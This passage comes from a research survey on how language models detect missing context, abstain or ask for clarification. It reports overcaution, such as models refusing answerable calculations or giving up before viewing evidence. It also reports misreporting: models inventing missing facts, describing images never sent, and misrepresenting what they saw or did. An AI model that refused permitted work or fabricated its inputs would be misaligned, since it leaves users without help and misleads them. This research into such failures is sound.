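- R(p, q) is the expected loss, meaning the average of ℓ(q, y) when y follows p.
- E[…] is an average over the intents, weighted by p(z | x).

The loss has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. A perfect predictor that sees only x therefore predicts p and has expected loss R(p, p). The model's expected loss exceeds this by R(p, q) − R(p, p). This excess is the epistemic part, because a better model would shrink it without any new input.

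Now let the perfect predictor learn the intent as well. If the intent is z, it predicts p_z and has an expected loss of R(p_z, p_z). Nobody knows beforehand which intent will turn out to be the real one, so the loss to expect after a clarification is the average, E[R(p_z, p_z)]. The clarification has then removed R(p, p) − E[R(p_z, p_z)]. This can't be negative, since a predictor that learns the intent could always ignore it and do no worse than before. Adding up the parts gives

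R(p, q) = E[R(p_z, p_z)] + (R(p, p) − E[R(p_z, p_z)]) + (R(p, q) − R(p, p)).

Everything on the right cancels except R(p, q), so the equation always holds. The middle quantity is specification uncertainty, the part of aleatoric uncertainty that would vanish if the user's full intent were revealed.

The loss ℓ(q, y) = −log₂ q(y) penalizes a model heavily for giving the correct answer a low probability. With this loss, R(p, p) is the entropy H(p), and each part can be expressed in bits.

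| Part | Entropy form | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric | E[H(p_z)] | Abstain |
| Specification | H(p) − E[H(p_z)] | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | Σ p(y) log₂(p(y) / q(y)) | Improve the model |

The specification part is the mutual information between the answer and the intent, which Hou and colleagues estimate. Neither a clarification nor a better model reduces the residual part, so abstaining is the only way to avoid it.

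### Four cases in bits

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) begin *What Is a Clarification?* with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose users mean each film half the time and the model knows both answers. Before a clarification, the two answers are equally likely, so H(p) is 1 bit. Afterwards the answer is certain, so E[H(p_z)] is 0. The whole bit is specification uncertainty, so the model should ask which film the user means.

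If someone asks how a fair coin will land, the two answers are again equally likely and H(p) is again 1 bit. But this request is complete, so the whole bit is residual aleatoric uncertainty, and asking the user a clarifying question would not reduce it.

The railway station example has only one correct year, so H(p) is 0. If the model gives that year a probability of one half, its expected loss is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, all of it epistemic.

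Finally, suppose a request has two readings, and the answer to each is certain but different. If 95% of users mean one reading and 5% mean the other, H(p) is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits.

| Case | Expected loss (bits) | Residual | Specification | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely films | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Station date, model half sure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
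| Two readings, 95% and 5% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

A total of 1 bit can therefore require three different actions. In the last case, 0.29 bits also looks small however much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the request is to delete "the old folder", and deleting the wrong one would lose the user 1,000 minutes of work. Acting on the likelier reading, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, would lose an average of 50 minutes, while asking might take one. If the wrong folder took only two minutes to restore, the entropy would be the same, but guessing would lose an average of six seconds and the question would be a nuisance.

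*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly for starting from decisions, because two categories can't hold all the concepts researchers have put into them. Vashurin and colleagues' general equation allows this, since it also works with losses other than the logarithmic one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, specification uncertainty is the expected increase in the chance of being right, which is 0.5 for the two films and 0.05 for the last case. If the loss is instead the time actually lost to a wrong deletion, specification uncertainty would be 50 minutes. Someone would still have to specify that loss, which was already the difficulty with Chow's rule for rejecting characters.

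The coin example also shows how Vashurin and colleagues' approach differs from the earlier methods. Hou and colleagues and Walha and colleagues would label the coin's entire bit of uncertainty epistemic, which suggests that the model needs improving even though it already knows the exact odds. Their reading is correct only if the intent fully determines the answer. That is true of most trivia questions, so the difference matters less for AmbigQA than for forecasts or medical prognoses.

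### How well the measure detects missing context

The films and the coin produce the same even split of answers, so distinguishing them also requires a set of possible intents. In the text experiments, Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write five clarifications of each input. Four different small models then answered each clarified input ten times, giving 200 answers per original input. The researchers counted variation across clarifications within a model as specification uncertainty, disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty, and the rest as residual uncertainty.

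They used two sets of questions. The first had 1,000 conversational questions, each paired with an intact short passage and a damaged copy that lacked the sentences supporting the answer. The second had 1,971 AmbigQA questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. For comparison, they measured ordinary total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the group's answers to the input as given. They repeated the test with two groups of five Gemma models that they had trained further on clear and clarified AmbigQA questions. The table gives the AUROC for each.

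| Answering models | Damaged passages, specification | Damaged passages, ordinary total | AmbigQA, specification | AmbigQA, ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group of four | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Five Gemma E2B models | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Five Gemma E4B models | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The new measure barely helped the mixed group on damaged passages. Ordinary uncertainty was no better than guessing on AmbigQA, and specification uncertainty was better but still weak. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever specification uncertainty was high would often bother users who had been clear.

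The models' accuracy helps explain the difference. The mixed group answered 92% of the questions correctly with the intact passage and 36% with the damaged one. Models that could find the answer in the passage became unsure when the answer was removed, so any measure of uncertainty would rise. On AmbigQA, the group correctly answered only 36% of the clear questions and 32% of the ambiguous ones. It often didn't know the answer even when the question was clear, and this lack of knowledge added so much to the total uncertainty that it hid the effect of ambiguity.

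On damaged passages, the mixed group also benefited from combining different models, which tend to fill a gap with different guesses. Their disagreement alone, without any clarifications, reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with about 0.60 in the Gemma groups. When Vashurin and colleagues tested each of the four models by itself, the AUROC of ordinary uncertainty fell to between 0.70 and 0.73, while that of specification uncertainty stayed at 0.77 or 0.78. The new measure is therefore more useful to someone running only one model than the comparison of 0.79 with 0.78 suggests.

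The pattern was similar for images and sound. As the researchers covered more of an object in a photograph, only specification uncertainty kept growing as a share of the total. When they read the passages aloud and left the damaged ones incomplete, specification uncertainty scored 0.77, against 0.74 for ordinary uncertainty.

The other two parts are harder to match to their actions in practice. On clear AmbigQA questions, the residual part predicted wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72 for the mixed group and 0.77 to 0.81 for the Gemma groups. But a clear trivia question has a fixed answer, so its true residual uncertainty should be close to zero, and the estimate must be reflecting gaps in the models' knowledge. A model that hasn't learned a date spreads its probability over several years, and the method counts this spread as randomness in the world unless the models' predictions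 also differ from one another. A high residual score on a trivia question may therefore call for a search or a better model instead of abstention.

Imagined clarifications are also a poor replacement for real ones. When the mixed group averaged its predictions over the clarifications, its accuracy on damaged passages rose from 36% to 47%, still far below the 92% it reached with the real text. On AmbigQA, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points on ambiguous questions and by 6 on clear ones, which had nothing to clarify. Part of the gain probably came from knowledge that GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, added in its rewrites.

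### Clarifications that the model does not think of

Every method of this kind depends on the list of possible intents. If the model's clarifications cover only the 2016 *Jungle Book*, they all produce the answer Scarlett Johansson. Specification uncertainty then falls from 1 bit to 0, the same score as for a complete request, so the method fails to detect the missing input.

Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their appendix on limitations. Specification uncertainty can look too small if the generator's intents are less diverse than the real ones, and too large if the generator proposes implausible intents. They argue that the dependence is unavoidable because splitting the loss requires some model of what users might mean. They also report that specification uncertainty detected missing input better than the other two parts with every generator they tried, including an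 image model that filled in covered areas without any language model.

The first reply is right. The second shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular generator, but not that it would hold if the generator overlooked the relevant fact, and the experiments made such oversights unlikely. For AmbigQA, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna a checklist covering unclear references, names with several meanings, times, places and types of answer. For damaged passages, the prompt told it to identify the missing fact, which the question nearly named. If a story no longer mentions the color of a door, the generator can infer from "What color was the door?" that it should invent a color.

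This may also be why damaged passages were easier than AmbigQA. Huang and colleagues expect the reverse, because the wording of an ambiguous request already contains its competing readings, whereas a withheld fact about the case is absent from it. They compare such withheld facts to the "inference gap" in medicine, the distance between what a doctor knows at the bedside and the evidence needed to decide about that patient. The test passages marked where information was missing, which a patient's first description of a symptom usually doesn't do.

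Hou and colleagues come closest to measuring how much poor clarifications lower performance. When they replaced GPT-4's clarifications with those in the AmbigQA annotations, the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.898. On a second dataset, of unclear instructions, it rose from 0.813 to 0.967. They attribute the lower scores on AmbigQA to ambiguities that are hard to find. The comparison probably overstates what a better generator could achieve, because the annotations partly reveal which questions are ambiguous. Even so, finding the right clarifications seems to be a larger obstacle than comparing the answers.

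Tang and colleagues tested how many valid answers to AmbigQA questions a model can produce. Larger models produced more, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. The researchers distinguish world ambiguity, which covers all the answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, which covers only those the model can produce. Their method, CircleClar, estimates model ambiguity. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarification that should lead to each one, and then answers its own clarifications. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably reaches it again.

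Tang and colleagues argue that a model that knows only one reading of a question has no alternative it can meaningfully act on. This is true of a model working alone, but a user who meant the 1967 film still gets the wrong name. A model that had heard of the film without knowing its cast could ask which one the user meant and then look up the answer.

Private information is easier to handle in one respect. A model can imagine a low budget and a high one, and see that they lead to different laptops, without knowing the buyer's actual budget. It only has to think of budget as something that could matter.

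Sampling hundreds of answers is also slow, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) calls for quicker methods in medical question answering, where users can't wait long for a reply. A faster method is to ask the model directly. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent rates how underspecified the user's request is before each action, separately from its confidence in the action itself. A rating of 0.5 means at least one detail is open and the user probably has a preference about it, and a rating of 1 means critical details are missing. The agent produces both ratings in the same pass as its next action, so it needs no extra samples. But an agent that never thinks of heart conditions will rate a request for a marathon plan as complete.

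## Questions and problems with a needed fact removed, 2025

When a model answers an AmbigQA question wrongly, it may have missed a second reading or it may lack the fact. Mathematics and logic problems make it easier to tell these causes apart because they require little outside knowledge. A researcher who deletes one number from a solvable problem knows what is missing and can often prove that the remaining text doesn't determine the answer. Several tests from 2025 use such problems.

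### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) describes a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that connect them, known values for some of them, and a target variable to work out. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. *QuestBench* uses problems that become solvable once the model learns one more value.

In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If she started with x₀ eggs, ate x₁ and has y left, then y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1. The model can say that it needs no further information, ask how many eggs Janet had at first, or ask how many she ate. Only asking how many she had at first helps. If the reply is 12, she has 11 left.

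A solver can find the right question by working backwards from the target. Here y depends on x₀ and x₁, and the problem already gives x₁, so the solver should ask for x₀. Harder problems take more steps. The logic problems in QuestBench consist of rules about an imaginary person called Alice. Suppose that Alice is pleasant if she is both smart and strange, that she is strange if she is pleasant, and that she is strange if she is jittery. We know that she is smart and want to know whether she is pleasant. It is enough to ask whether she is strange. If she is, she must be pleasant by the first rule, and if she isn't, she can't be pleasant by the second. Asking whether she is jittery helps only if the answer is yes. The actual problems averaged about 38 properties and 48 rules.

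In the planning problems, the model sees part of an arrangement of toy blocks and has to find the shortest series of moves to a goal. It may first need to ask where one block is. The arithmetic problems come as school word problems and as bare equations.

OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 98% of the equation problems and 91% of the word problems, but for only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. Part of the difference comes from the number of options, which averaged three or four for the equation and word problems and about 40 for the logic and planning problems. Still, a simple program that searched to a depth of ten steps solved over 99% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems.

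Difficulty with the underlying reasoning doesn't fully explain these scores. Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only problems that a model could then solve in at least one version. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed this check on all 1,150 logic problems but chose the right question for only 37% of them. The check was lenient because models could guess the yes-or-no answers to the logic problems. On planning problems, the same filter raised most models' scores by several percentage points, so reasoning ability matters there.

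In these tests, the model chose from a list of questions, which is a strong hint that something may be missing. In a separate test without this hint, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told models to solve each one or reply "not sure". They scored the "not sure" replies with F1. The table compares results from both tests when the prompt had no worked examples. The last column gives the F1 score for replying "not sure" at random, about as often as problems were incomplete.

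| Problems | Right question, o1-preview | Right question, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | "Not sure" F1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | "Not sure" F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 98% | 97% | 22 | 43 |
| Word problems | 91% | 85% | 37 | 50 |
| Logic | 50% | 37% | 61 | 42 |
| Planning | 42% | 47% | 1 | 42 |

Gemini almost always found the missing number in an equation problem when it had a list of questions, but without the list it usually didn't report that a number was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on equations rose from 65 when prompted to answer directly to 97 when prompted to reason step by step first. No such prompt change made the larger models reliable on planning problems. About 42% of these problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o responded "not sure" only 0.7% of the time when answering directly.

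Li and colleagues then checked whether models that were better at detecting when a problem was incomplete were also better at choosing what to ask about it. The rank correlations were only 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning, 0.26 for word problems and 0.29 for equations. This supports treating the two steps separately, as the first section of this report does. The 98% for equations is therefore weak evidence of how often o1-preview would have noticed the gap unprompted.

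### Declining to answer

AbstentionBench, the benchmark of 20 datasets that includes SQuAD 2.0, tests whether a model declines to answer when it should, without requiring it to name the missing fact. Its more than 35,000 questions also cover other problems, such as false assumptions and questions that nobody can answer. Kirichenko and colleagues divide questions with missing information into "underspecified context", where the background lacks a key detail, and "underspecified intent", where the question leaves unclear what the user wants. Their opening example is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight.

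For three of the datasets, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A model might see only "How many eggs does she have now?" without being told who "she" is. These gaps are much easier to notice than the carefully planted ones in SQuAD 2.0, so a model that answers anyway has failed an easy test.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The broad definition of abstention included saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification and answering only part of the question. A reply that asks for the dog's weight therefore counts the same as a bare refusal, although only asking helps the owner. The main score was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. The researchers focused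 on it because models rarely abstained when they shouldn't.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Qwen 2.5 32B had one of the best averages, but questions with missing information were among its persistent weaknesses. Models with higher accuracy abstained more reliably on the shortened school mathematics problems but abstained less on questions about recent events.

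Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to write out long reasoning before they answer reduced abstention by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the same training had made the models more accurate. When a problem lacked its background, the reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

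Longer thinking did not help either. The researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, it solved more of the complete problems, but it abstained about as often on one dataset of incomplete problems and less often on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect.

### Why reasoning training reduced abstention

Models often expressed doubts in their working that they left out of their final answers. They had therefore noticed some of the missing facts, and later work on their internal activations also suggests this. Something in their training must have made them more likely to give a definite answer than to say the problem was incomplete.

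One possible cause is reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer. In this training, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and an update makes the kind of text that led to a correct result more likely. If every problem is solvable, "I don't know" is never rewarded, so training does nothing to preserve that response. It also never penalizes inventing a missing number, because no number is ever missing.

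In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and measured how often each one replied "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The prompt told the models to give this reply if they didn't know the answer. All four gave it less often after training. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave it to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

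Then they replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable ones from a dataset they call SUM, for Synthetic Unanswerable Math. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering solvable problems, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The original says that the numbers begin with 1, which makes the erased number 7, because the numbers 1 to 69 add up to 2,415 and the remaining 68 to 2,408. Without that condition, other solutions also fit. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which works if the numbers run from 27 to 44. A model trained with SUM observed that neither the first number nor the count was fixed, and replied that it didn't know.

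The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or a refusal of an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. The table shows the results when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set. The refusal columns use word problems that people wrote or checked, and the accuracy columns use solvable problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and AMC 23, a harder math competition.

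| Model | Refusals, standard training | Refusals, 10% SUM | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, 10% SUM | AMC 23, standard | AMC 23, 10% SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% | 57% | 47% |

This is good evidence that the choice of training problems matters, because the researchers changed the mixture and refusals returned in three of the four models. The smallest model barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. The lost accuracy on AMC 23 also matters, because this reward makes it best for a model to refuse whenever a problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. The model may therefore give up on hard problems that it could sometimes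 solve.

Shi and colleagues also found that the habit of refusing carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The mathematics results are more convincing because some of those problems were solvable.

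Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, though. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through three stages of training: imitating example responses, learning from people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Abstention generally rose during the first two stages and fell in the last. For questions with missing background, however, it dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example responses covered few incomplete questions. If so, the cause was much the same as in the experiment with SUM, but it took effect earlier in training.

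Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better policy whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". Asking for clarification typically scores 0 too. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will favor models that guess.

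Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This is the same scoring as the earlier example of Chow's rule with penalties of 0, 1 and 10, shifted by one point, and under either the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to build such thresholds into the main benchmarks instead of adding another hallucination test that developers can ignore.

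Kalai and colleagues support the argument with a proof and the survey of benchmarks, but they did not retrain a model with changed grading. The SUM results are the closest thing to a test, and they support the argument only partly. Shi and colleagues never deducted points for wrong answers. On solvable problems they kept the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize, where a wrong answer and a refusal both earn 0. Refusals returned anyway, because the training set now contained problems on which refusing was correct. For missing context, including such problems may matter more than penalizing errors.

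Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover some cases of missing context. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Nothing in the prompt or the response shows that the answer is wrong. A penalty for wrong answers would still discourage guessing if the model had enough doubt about what the user meant. But a model that is 95% sure the user means cellphones would answer under a 90% confidence threshold.

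### Restoring abstention

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that describes when the model shouldn't answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstention. They doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness, but the improvement does show that the models had some ability they weren't using.

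Later studies confirmed the effect of reasoning training in more models and looked for training methods that would remove it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers six model families. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did, and comparisons with their instruction-tuned versions again showed that reasoning training caused the gap. The models also wrote at great length about problems they should have declined. Because a solver should stop once it finds that a necessary fact is missing, the researchers rewarded shorter reasoning, and abstention improved.

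Training on incomplete problems does not have to reduce accuracy, either. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that were trained by reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, then tested on 450 difficult but solvable mathematics problems. The models solved slightly more of these within eight attempts than they had before training, and they wrote shorter answers with less fruitless second-guessing. This is better than the losses on AMC 23, though allowing eight attempts can hide an occasional needless refusal, since a model can refuse on one attempt and solve the problem on another.

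If a model only refuses to answer, the user still has to work out what was missing. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) therefore measures more than refusal. It removes conditions from school mathematics problems, records whether the model asks for them, supplies a reply from a simulated user, and then checks the final answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also allows a conditional answer, such as "11 if she started with 12". Its 274 problems have missing or contradictory premises of six kinds, and none of the models it lists did well on all six.

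### Newer models

Most of the models in the 2025 tests are now obsolete, and newer ones have produced mixed results on similar tasks. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (May 2026) tests models on 6,069 pairs of an image and a robot instruction, where the right response is to abstain. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained in only 39% of cases. Abstention averaged 41% when the instruction referred to something that wasn't there, but under 3% when the reference was ambiguous, so the more obvious gap was again easier to notice. Higher reasoning effort lowered abstention across the GPT-5.4 family, which suggests that the pattern from AbstentionBench persisted until at least spring 2026.

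*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about the Arctic, with the correct option either present or replaced by a wrong one. Models could also choose to abstain. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention therefore depended far more on a model's general caution than on whether a correct answer was available. A test using only the altered questions would have given ChatGPT Astra a high score, although it abstained almost as often on the intact ones. The experiment is only a partial test of noticing missing context, because recognizing that the correct option is missing also requires knowing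 the right answer, as in the "none of the above" experiment by Kadavath and colleagues.

The best recent scores come from *EarthRecord* (2026), a November benchmark in which agents answer questions about decades of satellite images. Each model had 36 runs in which the evidence was insufficient and it should have said so. Ten models said so in at least 30 of these runs, including GPT-6.1 Sol in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. Gemini 3 Flash did in 5. With so few runs, the order of the leading models means little, but they scored far above the early results on planning problems.

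*EarthRecord* also has questions that the agent can answer from the evidence, and the leading models differ on these. The table shows how often three models abstained on each kind of question. Recognition questions require the agent to identify something in the images, and computable questions have answers it can calculate.

| Model | Insufficient evidence | Recognition | Computable |
|---|---|---|---|
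| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 runs | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 runs | 40.2% | 41.4% |

GPT-6 Luna correctly abstained 33 times, but it also refused four in ten calculations, which makes the abstentions much less impressive. GPT-6.1 Sol usually gave up on recognition questions after two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image. It declined 19 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 6 of those 19 correctly every time. A model that declines before looking at the evidence has failed to judge whether it could find the missing fact. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly avoided both mistakes, so a model can now be good at recognizing missing context on this kind of task without refusing widely.

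### Comparing two versions of a document

*AbsenceBench* tests a different ability from recognizing that a needed fact is missing. The model receives a complete document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, and it has to list the deletions. The documents are poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended thinking had the highest average F1 in the original study, 71.2. It scored 87 on poems and 95 on number sequences but only 31 on pull requests.

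Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. The three models tested scored about 99.5 when lines from *Harry Potter* were inserted into poems instead of lines being deleted. *AbsenceBench* attributes the difference to attention, which models use to relate parts of a text to each other. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that other tokens can match against. An inserted line has keys, but a deletion leaves nothing to match. This would also explain why placeholders raised scores by 35.7% on average. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because isolated gaps are harder to spot than long ones.

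The prompt in *AbsenceBench* includes all the missing text and a warning that lines may be missing. An ordinary file-comparison program could list the deletions without understanding the poem. In the dog prescription example, the model has no complete version to compare with the owner's message. It has to know that a dose per kilogram requires a weight and notice that the message doesn't give one. A model could easily do this and still fail to track every line of an 800-line poem, so a low score on *AbsenceBench* is weak evidence that a model can't recognize missing context.

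Models can overcome the difficulty with gaps too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on poems and number sequences. While thinking, it wrote an average of 5.7 times as many tokens as the original documents contained. The researchers suggest that such models may find what is missing by reconstructing the original as they think.

Finding omissions without the original remains hard. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers secretly removed two members from lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms, or added wrong ones, then had models review the lists. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered only 10 to 15% of the missing members and detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. A frontier model seemed to detect the two at more similar rates, but it suggested extra members about as often when a list was complete.

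*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes written by AI. The checker can quote a sentence that gives a wrong dose, but it has nothing to quote when a symptom is omitted. A placeholder can't help, because whoever inserted it would already have to know where the gap was. The best prompt from an automated search for better instructions had the checker list items and look for each one. This gives the checker something specific to look for, but it can catch an omission only if the missing item is on its list.

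## Missing attachments and missing personal facts in conversation

Models should notice missing attachments much more easily than missing personal facts, because the request often mentions the attachment. If a user asks "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and attaches nothing, the question mentions the missing X-ray, whereas a request for a marathon plan doesn't reveal that the runner has a heart condition. Chat tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this expectation, but in some of them models confidently described X-rays that nobody had sent.

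### Images that nobody sent

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions like the one about the fracture, without giving them any images. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, geography and art. The researchers counted a response as a "mirage" if it described an image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. With no added instructions, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions that evaluators commonly use with image questions, most models produced them 90 to 100% of the time.

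Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages, in which a model invents an entire image and then reasons from it, from ordinary hallucinations, in which it adds false details to an image it received. The models often invented details as specific as license plates and expiration dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that it had not received, 200 times for each kind. It often reported normal findings, but it reported diseases more often overall. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most frequent diagnoses. A user whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

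Models often get the right answer without the image, which may be why they learn to answer without it. Across six widely used image and video benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Models can evidently infer many of the answers from the wording and structure of such questions.

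Telling GPT-5.1 that it had no images and should guess lowered its score on one benchmark. It did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in only 5. Asadi and colleagues infer that models guess differently when they behave as if they had seen an image, though they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. A developer who selects models by benchmark accuracy may therefore favor those that don't recognize that images are missing.

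The researchers tried to repair three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left only about a quarter of the questions. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so some of the drop must come from the selection, which kept questions that tend to mislead models, and the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 can hardly use images.

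A model can also ignore an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can see this from the response alone, so it compares the model's responses to the same question with and without the image. If removing the image makes no difference, the model probably wasn't relying on it.

### Training models to report missing inputs

OpenAI had already trained a model to admit that it lacked an image. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company gave the model tasks that it could not complete, such as ones with broken tools or user requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for saying so. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, after deleting all the charts. The table compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. The first three rows show the share of responses that misrepresented what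 the model had seen or done. The last row shows the share of AbstentionBench questions on which the model should have abstained but didn't.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the chart | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% |

Failures fell by about nine tenths on the missing-chart test but by only a sixth on AbstentionBench. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, the largest improvements came on tests that closely resembled the training tasks, while AbstentionBench includes many questions that don't mention an attachment or a tool, such as the one that asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight.

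The 9% is also hard to reconcile with the high mirage rates that Asadi and colleagues found seven months later in a group of models that included GPT-5. Their average includes models from other companies and versions run with little or no reasoning, and their questions covered much more than charts. Training on missing charts and similar gaps may also do little to help a model notice that a photograph of a street or a rash is missing.

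Newer system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, include similar tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in one set require tools the model doesn't have, such as code execution or database access. Prompts in the other refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports the results for two models.

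| Model | No invention, missing tool | No invention, missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |

These figures are the share of responses without a hallucination, although CCStartup's article at one point calls them hallucination rates. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore made something up for about one in twelve prompts with missing context, which is a fairly high rate for gaps that a careful reader would see at once.

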